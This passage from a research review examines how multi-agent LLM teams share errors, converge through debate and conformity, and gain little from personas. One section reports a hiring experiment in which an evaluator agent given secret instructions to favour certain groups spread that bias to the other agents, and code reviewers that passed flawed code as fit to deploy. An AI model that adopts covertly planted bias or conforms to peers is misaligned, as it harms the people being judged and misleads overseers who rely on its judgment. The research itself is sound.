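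Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together without using questions that have known answers. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' replies together, which depends on the patterns they share. They then subtracted the part explained by how often each character appears. The score for joint failure was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in meaning made no difference on its own. The link between shared patterns and joint failure held on all ten benchmarks, but it was modest (a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for ability and similarity in meaning), and they did not test whether teams chosen this way vote more accurately.

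Models also make similar errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although that comes from earlier research on other forecasts. Some correlation is inevitable, because an event that nobody expected makes all forecasters, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. By the formula for effective votes, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

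### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Many tasks, such as brainstorming or drafting several versions of a text, have no single right answer. On these tasks, repetition wastes the extra agents even if none of them makes a mistake. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 real requests of this kind, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical.

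When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. In a pool of responses from 25 models, the 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight models. They might all have come from one if each model had its own style and ideas. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to advertise a range of phone cases.

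Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, though their revised paper describes this comparison as just a reference for the scale. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

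The two groups agree that models mostly use the same few metaphors for time. Of 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither group has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

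Tieman and Markou compared copies of one model with different models on the same 100 requests. With their embedding method, repeated responses from one model had an average similarity of 0.80, ranging from 0.73 to 0.87 across models. Pairs of different models ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. The ranges overlap, so some pairs of different models give responses as similar in meaning as those from copies of a single model whose responses vary more. For a designer who adds a second model to get more ideas, the choice of model may matter more than the decision to add one.

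### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Two models can fail on the same questions without sharing a flaw, because some questions are hard. If difficulty explains most of the joint failures, the models may be as independent as different models can be, and comparing them with voters who fail at random makes them look worse than they are.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate the two explanations using the answers of 395 models to 27,842 questions. He first measured chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which is near zero when two models overlap no more than their individual error rates would suggest. The median was 0.498. He then fitted a two-parameter item-response model, a standard tool in educational testing. It estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and it predicts how likely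 each model is to answer correctly. If two models fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions implies, their residuals, the differences between predicted and actual results, will be positively correlated. The median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero.

In a follow-up with ten models and 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small positive link between the mistakes of models from different families (estimate 0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093). When he grouped models by their failures, the groups had almost no relation to which company made each model. Kim and colleagues did find an effect of company, but at 2 to 7 percentage points, it may be too small to produce visible groups.

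Zinner published this working paper on the Future Shock website, and it has not been peer reviewed. The public files don't include the raw data needed to repeat the analyses, and only about 4% of the possible model pairs in the large dataset had enough questions in common to compare. The fall from 0.498 to −0.018 is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two numbers measure different things. An item-response model of this kind uses only whether an answer was right, so it can't explain why two models choose the same wrong option.

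A deeper problem is that the adjustment infers difficulty from the models' own failures. If nearly all models learned the same misconception from the same websites, they would all miss the questions that depend on it, the item-response model would classify those questions as hard, and the residuals would not show the shared flaw. Human answers could help, because a question that most people get right and most models get wrong is better evidence of a shared flaw than one that both get wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations can't distinguish the effect of shared training text from that of question properties or answer-key errors, although they estimate that answer-key errors account for little.

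Tieman and Markou's correction accounts for tempting wrong options on each question, but it uses each model's average error rate to estimate how often two models would both be wrong. Hard questions make both models fail at once, so some of the remaining agreement may be due to question difficulty.

If several questions depended on the same piece of missing knowledge, models would tend to get them right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no such groups of questions in independent answers from one model. Groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After correcting for guessing, Ali found only a marginal pattern,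 which he traced to that model and two pairs of nearly identical models. This fits Zinner's result, in that a large pool of models shows little extra dependence once skill and difficulty are accounted for, except among nearly identical models.

The best evidence that weights also matter comes from comparing answers to identical questions. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, the correlation was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. Both cases used the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The 0.591 reflects some mixture of difficulty and flaws common to all the models, and their data aren't enough to determine the proportions.

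### What changing the model can fix

If every model in a team is wrong, for whatever reason, then a vote, a router that picks one model, or any other method that returns one of their answers must be wrong too. *CO · FAILURE*, a research project page, gives the maximum accuracy of these methods as 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models miss. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so β was 1.6%. A majority vote among them was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote fell well short of the maximum because the models with the right answer were often in the minority.

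The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. Exactly two might be wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest. Then β is zero, but a majority vote is wrong 75% of the time. Alternatively, all three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one on the rest. Then β and the error rate of the vote are both 25%. A designer with a set of test questions should therefore measure the accuracy of the whole team instead of inferring it from pairs.

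The benefit of replacing some copies with other models depends on why the copies fail together. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, a vote of five copies was right 67.8% of the time. Suppose five different models with the same accuracy vote instead. If the same questions are equally hard for all of them, the vote is no more accurate. If each model's weak points are unrelated to the others', the five behave like independent voters and the vote is right 83.7% of the time. Real teams will usually fall somewhere in between.

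When agents fail together because a task is difficult, they need a different remedy, such as a stronger model or information that none of them had. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better individual models or grounding, which means giving a model reliable source text. To find out which remedy suits a task, a designer can collect questions with known answers, run one model twice and a second model of similar ability once, and compare the error correlation between the two runs of the first model with the correlation between the two models. If they are nearly the same, swapping models will probably not help.

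## Does discussion make copies converge?

The error correlations in the last section came from agents that answered separately. When agents can read each other's answers, ten copies of a model may give the same answer because their weights favour it, or because some copies gave it first and the others followed. To separate these causes, an experiment has to compare agents that talk with agents that reconsider the same questions without talking.

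### How a debate changes answers

The usual form of multi-agent debate comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which Du, Li and colleagues released in 2023. Its rounds of revision are meant to let an agent correct a mistake after reading a better argument.

In each round, some agents abandon a right answer and others correct a wrong one. Suppose a share p of the agents is right before the round, a share v of those agents lose the right answer, and a share r of the agents that were wrong find it. The share that is right afterwards is

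p − pv + (1 − p)r

A round of discussion raises accuracy only if (1 − p)r is larger than pv, where p is the share of agents that start out right, r is the rate at which wrong agents correct themselves, and v is the rate at which right agents switch to a wrong answer. This condition is harder to meet when more agents start out right, because more can switch to a wrong answer and fewer have one to correct. If 80% start out right, wrong agents have to correct themselves more than four times as often as right agents switch to a wrong answer.

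Whether discussion helps depends largely on why agents change their answers. If they only adopt the most common answer, they will improve on questions where most of them started right and get worse on the others. The final vote will be the same as a vote taken before the debate, which would have used far less compute.

### The formal argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalize this reasoning as a theorem in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

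Say five copies start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. If four of the five answer correctly, every agent's weights become 11 and 4, and its chance of being right rises to 73%. If only two answer correctly, the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance falls to 60%. On average 3.5 of the five are right, which gives weights of 10.5 and 4.5, or 70% again. For an agent with total weight A that reads n answers, each right with probability p,

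expected new chance = (Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can drift towards the right answer or away from it, but over many debates the agents end up, on average, as accurate as they began. The theorem requires an agent's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, which is true of copies with the same prompt. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for teams of unequal agents, in which a team-wide measure of belief is a martingale.

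Debate can make the majority vote slightly less accurate even though each agent's average accuracy stays the same. In the example, a majority of five agents is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% of the time after one round. By then, all five agents have adjusted their weights in response to the same five answers, so their votes are no longer independent.

The model leaves out what supporters consider the main benefit of debate, that agents can weigh each other's reasons. Agents in the model only count their peers' answers, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. Debate can therefore do better than the theorem predicts, but only if right answers persuade agents more than their number alone would, which has to be tested by experiment.

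Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of each of two small models on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy across the seven sets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
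| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote without debate did best and needed only five answers, while five rounds of debate needed 30. Debates in which each agent saw only some of its peers gave similar results, and debates run through a central agent did worse. Debate beat voting on a few sets, such as the common-sense questions, where two rounds raised Qwen's accuracy from 83.0% to 85.7%. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy was 81.4% for one agent, 99% for a vote and 67% for a vote after five rounds of debate. The neutral model would not predict so large a drop, so the agents there probably followed wrong answers more readily than right ones.

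The researchers then tried to bias the debate towards right answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they used the majority answer as a substitute. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in another, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These debates averaged between 74% and 76%, better than ordinary debate but just short of the vote without any debate.

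### Revising alone and revising together

Debate gives agents both a chance to reconsider and their peers' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing debate with self-correction. Teams of ten copies of one small model worked for three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer and the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended in a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

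In the table, agreement is the average share of the ten agents that gave the team's most common answer in the last round.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, revising alone | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, revising alone | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
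| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |

Debate was less accurate in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be chance. It also used about 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent read the reasoning of nine others. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem with debate and 5,396 without it.

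A single Qwen agent answering once solved 25.6% of the GSM-Hard problems. Debate more than doubled that score, but so did self-correction, in which agents revised their answers alone. The first prompt asked for no more than four lines, so the later rounds may have helped mainly by giving the agents more room to calculate. In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' work on the same problem, and Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard, higher than after debate.

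Much of the agreement among the Qwen copies arose without discussion. On GSM-Hard, an average of 58.4% gave the same answer in the first round, before seeing each other's work. After two revisions, this rose to 73.0% among copies that worked alone and 83.5% among those that debated. Revising alone therefore produced more than half of the increase seen with debate. On MMLU-Hard, 87.2% already agreed in the first round, and debate raised this only to 90.1%. Most of the agreement there came from shared weights or from questions with an obvious answer.

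Qwen gained so little because its agents lost right answers about as often as they found them. In the last round on MMLU-Hard, 12.9% of the agents with a right answer abandoned it, while 18.9% of those with a wrong answer corrected it. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this exchange as constructive, but about 60% of the agents were right at that point. That means roughly eight of every 100 agents lost the right answer and eight found it, much as the martingale argument predicts.

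Ministral failed in a different way on GSM-Hard. In the last round, 70.0% of its agents with a right answer gave it up, and agreement fell instead of rising. Its score was also much lower when agents read unrelated reasoning than when they revised alone, which suggests that the extra text confused the model. In 100 cases, Ministral teams succeeded by revising alone but failed by debating, and in 56 of those, most agents had been right in the first round.

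Debate also reduces the number of questions on which a selector has a right answer to choose. When Qwen copies revised alone on MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten had the right answer on 87.7% of the questions, compared with 74.3% after debate. This drop is stronger evidence against debate than the gap between each figure and the team's accuracy, which Bertalanič and Fortuna emphasize more and take as a sign that debating teams discard right answers. The gap is weak evidence because it was larger when the copies revised alone (21.0 points, compared with 13.7 after debate).

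Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered first-round agreement among Qwen copies on GSM-Hard from 58.4% to 49.5%. After debate, however, agreement reached 82.5%, almost the same as at the lower temperature. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine reduced final agreement only to 78.4%, and accuracy was still lower than when agents revised alone.

These results may not apply to stronger models. In a preliminary test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, agreement after debate reached 96.5%, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard, compared with 63.0% when the copies revised alone. But debate did help Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on MMLU-Hard. It scored 90.0% after debate, 87.0% after revising alone and 86.0% in a vote before any revision. In the second round of that debate, 3.3% of the agents went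 from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong, so right answers were more persuasive. The test had 100 questions, so the advantage over revising alone was three questions.

### Following a majority that has no reason to be right

When a question has a right answer, agents may converge because they recognise a good argument. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed this possibility by having copies of one model choose between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". Half of a group started with each label. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current labels, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons, and the program repeatedly swapped the labels at random to cancel any preference for one letter.

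The researchers describe each agent's behaviour with a formula from the physics of magnets. Let m be the difference between the shares of the group that support the two labels, from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent picks the first label is

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force". If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and picks at random. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first label, so that m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 picks it 59.9% of the time, almost exactly its current share. With a β of 3.75, which matches the behaviour of groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents, it does so 81.8% of the time. Above 1, each new choice tends to enlarge a small majority, and below 1 the majority fades back to an even split. Unanimity takes a stronger force, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents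 and 3.5 for 1,000.

Groups of 50 copies of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed unanimously in all 20 simulations. Groups of the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached unanimity in the time allowed. For most models, the tendency to agree weakens as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely above a certain size. In the April 2025 version of their preprint, De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no such limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000, the largest they tested.

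The cause of the limit is disputed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, because models are worse at noticing a slight majority in a long list, though they still recognise a strong one. De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and found that list length made no major difference in simple counting tasks. Both explanations are consistent with a group usually converging if it is small enough for its members to read the list correctly.

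The copies in these groups agree because they can see each other's choices and tend to join the larger side. Their agreement doesn't show which label is better, since neither is, and it can't come from a shared preference for one label, because the swapping removes any such preference. If fifty agents agree unanimously after discussing a real task, some of that agreement may arise in the same way. The tendency seems to get stronger as models improve, although the models in this study date from 2023 and 2024.

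### Facts that stay with one agent

In the teams described so far, all the agents had the same question and the same information. Discussion should be more useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this in people with a "hidden profile" task, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice and the facts that reveal the right one are spread among the members.

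For example, four agents might be choosing between two job candidates. All of them know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B, and each also knows one further strength of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows three strengths of A and two of B, but together they know five of B. A vote without discussion would choose A, so the agents can only choose correctly, for B, by telling each other what they know.

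Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test with groups of four copies of one Claude model. The groups discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Four agents voting at random would give it at least three votes 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case, including for the models whose groups did badly.

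The models could therefore weigh the evidence once they had it. According to Anthropic, groups tend to converge on what everybody already knows, as human groups do. Members either don't mention their private facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed. The agents start with the same opinion because they have mostly the same information, and the discussion then confirms it. This cause of convergence is separate from shared weights, and a different model given the same misleading facts might well start with the same opinion. Anthropic reports no groups that mix models, so the test can't show whether they would do better.

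A system can avoid the problem by collecting the facts in one place before any agent recommends an option. An orchestrator could ask its subagents for everything they found instead of their conclusions. The near-perfect results of single agents suggest this would work whenever all the facts fit into one agent's context.

### Panels that review over several rounds

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, study panels closer to those that companies use. Each member of a panel is a copy of one model with its own persona and scores the same piece of work over five rounds, reading the group's earlier assessments in between. The researchers use three measures of how the scores change:

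- Conformity means that the variance of the members' scores falls from one round to the next.
- Polarization means that the average score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average changes less in each round than in the round before.

Suppose four reviewers score a program out of 5 in three successive rounds. They give 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the first round, 3, 4, 4 and 5 in the second, and 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the third. The scores converge, with their variance falling from 1.25 to 0.5 to 0.19. The average rises from 3.5 to 4.0 to 4.25, so the second rise is half the size of the first.

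Most of the real panels did too. Their variance usually fell by at least half, and the last change in the average was less than a fifth of the first. The average moved up to half a point towards one end of the scale. The researchers tested up to nine models per task, including some, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that were larger and more recent than those in the debate experiments above.

These patterns aren't harmful in themselves, because if a program improves every round, good reviewers will agree more, give higher scores and have less to change. Ganesh and colleagues also didn't test members revising their scores alone, so they can't say how much of the convergence came from discussion. Their three experiments give better evidence about the consequences of convergence.

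In the first, one agent wrote code for 280 Python and C++ tasks designed to invite security flaws, and four reviewers judged its security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The collaboration cut the overall rate of flaws by up to half. But some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds in code that the reviewers rated fit to deploy. These included letting an attacker choose where a website redirects its visitors and writing unchecked user input to a log. Several of these flaws became more common with more than one model.

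In the second experiment, four evaluators scored 8,000 synthetic résumés, made by writing 40 versions of each of 200 originals with different hints about gender and ethnicity. For two rounds, one evaluator had secret instructions to favour certain groups. The other evaluators' scores soon showed the same bias, which persisted after the researchers removed the instructions. The bias affected the final scores more when it was introduced in the early rounds, because panels changed their scores less later.

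The third experiment used 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2025. Three reviewer agents scored each paper, a fourth summarised their discussion and a fifth replied on behalf of the paper's authors. Over the rounds, the average scores of different research areas moved further apart, and the same areas gained or lost with every model. The gap could partly reflect real differences in quality that the panel came to recognise more clearly. Still, if the model happens to rate an area a little low in the first round, discussion will probably lower that area's scores further.

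Ganesh and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times with different random draws. The scores and the wording of the code varied between runs, but the same problems appeared every time.

### Do mixed groups converge too?

The majority-force formula does not require agents to share a model, because each agent sees only a list of names and labels. Discussion could therefore make different models converge too, even though they do not share weights. If each member of a mixed group followed the formula with its own β, a small majority would grow whenever the average β was above 1. De Marzo and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

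Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two teams that had five copies of each of two models. They used 100 questions of each kind and ran each test once.

| Team and questions | Revising alone | Debate | Better of the two models on its own, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 35.0% | 33.7% | 58.8% (Qwen) |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Hard | 51.7% | 48.3% | 60.7% (Qwen) |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 50.0% | 62.0% | 39.3% (Llama) |
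| Llama and Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 54.5% | 48.0% | 62.0% (Ministral) |

The mixed agents converged about as much as the copies had. In the last round, between 65% and 85% of them gave the answer that had been most common among their peers. On MMLU-Hard, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell during debate in both teams and rose when the agents revised alone.

The low score of Qwen with Llama on GSM-Hard is weak evidence about the effect of discussion, because the team scored only 35.0% without discussion. It may also be weak evidence about the effect of mixing models. In the first round, at least one of the ten mixed agents was right on 19.3% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten of Llama. Five copies of each model should not do so much worse than ten of either one, so the problems or the conditions probably differed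 between the tests.

Of these teams, Llama with Ministral provides the strongest evidence for discussion. On GSM-Hard, the team scored 12 points higher with debate than when revising alone, and well above either model debating with its own copies. On MMLU-Hard, debate lowered the team's score by 6.5 points. With 100 questions and one run, neither figure is precise, but together they suggest that the benefit depends on the task.

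Ganesh and colleagues report that mixing models did not remove the harms in any of their three experiments. Two of these were weak tests of mixing within a panel, because the agents who scored the work together were still copies. In the code experiment, the program's author ran on one model and all its reviewers on another, and in the peer-review experiment the three reviewers also shared a model. The hiring experiment gave each of the four evaluators a different model, yet the bias of one still spread to the rest and remained after its source was gone. This is the clearest sign that discussion can make agents converge even when they share no weights.

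A designer who uses several models to get independent judgments should collect those judgments before the agents talk to each other. If a discussion follows, the first answers are worth storing, because comparing them with the later ones shows which agents changed their answers and whether a majority was already right.

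## Do different prompts make copies independent?

Giving copies different personas is the easiest way to vary a team, but the copies still share the same weights and any misconceptions the model has learned. Personas therefore make the copies' errors more independent only if they change which questions each copy gets wrong. A sceptical reviewer and an author's advocate may write very different reviews of the login code and still overlook the same flaw.

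### Four levels of variety

Yang, Qu and colleagues, who derived the information bound described earlier, also tested personas and models separately and together. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and seven sets of questions on school mathematics, science, formal logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. Teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents either voted or debated for four rounds. The teams had one of four levels of variety:

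- Level 1: every agent runs on the same model with the same default prompt.
- Level 2: every agent runs on the same model but has its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.
- Level 3: the agents run on the three different models, all with the default prompt.
- Level 4: the agents differ in both model and persona.

For levels 1 and 2, the researchers ran a separate team on each of the three models and averaged the results. The table shows the best accuracy at any team size and the smallest team that matched 16 agents at level 1.

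| Level | Best accuracy, vote | Best accuracy, debate | Agents needed, vote | Agents needed, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical agents | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 | 16 |
| 2. Personas only | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 | 12 |
| 3. Models only | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 | 2 |

Personas alone raised the best vote score by half a point, different models by six points, and the two together by more than eleven. Two agents at level 4 scored 67.7% by vote, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. The paper bases its claim that 2 diverse agents can match or exceed 16 homogeneous ones on this result.

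The claim is weaker than it sounds because 65.3% is an average over three models rather than the score of the best one. On formal logic, where the paper gives results for each model, the mixed team with personas scored between 1.6 points below and 4.0 points above the best one-model team with personas when both had the same number of votes. Two-agent votes also have no majority when the agents disagree, so their scores depend on how the program breaks ties.

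All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to larger models or to agents that use tools. They also tested two OpenAI models on formal logic. Personas raised the accuracy of a vote among 16 copies of gpt-4.1-mini from 48.4% to 52.4%, and of gpt-5-mini from 6.3% to 49.2%. The second gain probably didn't come from variety. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 6.3% suggests a problem with the answers' format or the scoring that the persona prompts happened to fix.

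### Personas in one-model and mixed teams

In another comparison in the same paper, personas added an average of 7.5 points to votes of 16 agents, and as much as 24.7 points in one debate. Unlike the half-point gain, these gains measure the step from level 3 to level 4, because the teams with and without personas both use all three models. The printed average for 16 agents with personas, 81.1%, appears to be an error, because the seven results behind it average 78.3%. With 78.3%, the average gain is 4.6 points, close to the 5.3 points between levels 3 and 4 in the table above. The two comparisons still differ by up to five points in the accuracy they give for the same kind of team, so these gains are approximate.

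Personas added about half a point to the accuracy of teams of copies and about five points to that of mixed teams. The experiment doesn't explain the difference. The half point is an average over seven question sets, and the effect was larger on some of them. In votes of eight copies on formal logic, personas raised accuracy from 43.7% to 50.0% for Qwen, from 41.3% to 52.4% for Llama and from 32.5% to 37.3% for Mistral. On science questions, the average for the three models rose by only 0.2 points. Since the overall gain was so small, personas probably made no difference or did slight harm on most of the other sets.

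Even the gains on formal logic don't show that personas made errors more independent, because the teams without personas used a plain default prompt. A persona such as "careful logician" might make any copy reason more carefully. If so, giving all eight copies the same persona would work just as well. Testing this would require a team whose members all share one good persona, and none of the four levels has one.

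### Counting different outputs without an answer key

Yang, Qu and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning a team produces, which they call K*. It needs only the agents' outputs, not the right answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each of the n outputs into an embedding and scale it to length 1.
2. Make an n × n table of the similarity between every pair of embeddings, and divide every entry by n.
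3. Find the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. They add up to 1 and show how evenly the outputs are spread over independent directions.
4. Calculate the entropy H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ, and then K* = 2ᴴ.

For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the table has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 and K* = 2^0.469 = 1.38. For two outputs, K* ranges from 1 when they are identical to 2 when they are completely unrelated.

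The researchers report K* for votes on ARC, the set of science questions.

| Level | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical agents | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| 2. Personas only | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| 3. Models only | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| 4. Models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised K* more than three times as much as different models did, but different models raised accuracy far more. A designer who used K* to choose between levels 2 and 3 would have picked the less accurate team. Personas mostly changed how the copies wrote, which raises K* even when the answers are no better. Consistent with this, Tieman and Markou found that similarity in meaning alone did not predict which models would fail together.

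K* has some value as a rough guide to accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across all seven sets was 0.40, though this fell to 0.23 when the researchers used a different embedding model. K* predicted accuracy better when they calculated it only for the agents that answered correctly, and they concluded that variety among correct lines of reasoning drives performance. However, this version needs the answer key. It also tends to rise with accuracy, because a team with more correct agents will usually have a higher K* even if its members reason no more differently. For example, two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 give a K* of 1.38, while three outputs that each have that similarity to the others give 1.62.

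### Three roles on one model

If personas change wording more than reasoning, copies with different roles should still produce similar texts. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, which acted as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy wrote an explanation of up to 128 tokens for each of 100 school mathematics problems. The explanations had an average similarity of 0.888 and an "effective rank" of 2.17, on a scale from 1 for identical texts to 3 for fully independent ones. On harder problems, the average similarity was slightly higher, at about 0.90.

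Patel concludes that such a team is equivalent to roughly two independent agents, but that conclusion depends on the formula. Patel's measure, effective rank, takes the square roots of the eigenvalues that K* uses, rescales them to add up to 1, and applies the same entropy calculation. Taking square roots gives small differences more weight. Three texts with a similarity of 0.888 to each other have an effective rank of about 2.2 but a K* of 1.4. Neither number is an effective number of votes, because neither is calculated from the agents' errors.

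Patel also did not measure copies without roles or agents on different models, so we can't tell how much difference the roles made. Some similarity is expected because correct solutions to the same arithmetic problem resemble each other, and this model solved about four in five of the problems on its own. A different embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.908 on a subset of the problems, so the result also depends on the choice of embedding model.

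Patel then tried to use the differences between texts. Each agent revised its answer after reading extracts from the others, and agents with more unusual explanations got more weight in the vote. This scored 87%, compared with 84% for a plain vote of five samples, but both methods scored 85% when Patel repeated the test. In another version, Patel adjusted the embeddings mathematically until they were completely unrelated. That raised the effective rank to 3, but accuracy was only 83% in one run and 84% in the other. Patel acknowledges that these differences are within the 1 to 3 points by which each method varied between runs. The tests gave no reliable evidence that the agent with the most unusual explanation deserved more weight.

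### Roles and thinking styles for generating ideas

Different prompts ought to help most when the task is to produce ideas, because differences in the text can then be valuable in themselves. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, generated more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mainly with copies of DeepSeek-V3. For each way of organising a group, they held 50 separate discussions per topic, each producing one proposal. They measured variety with the Vendi Score, the same calculation as K*, applied to the finished proposals. The score agreed with expert judges in 87% of comparisons between two sets of proposals.

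Groups of junior researchers with no leader produced the most varied proposals, with a score of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.65, below even groups with no roles, though a designer might choose such experts to get different ideas. The expert groups' proposals did score higher for overall quality (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88), although the judge was also DeepSeek-V3.

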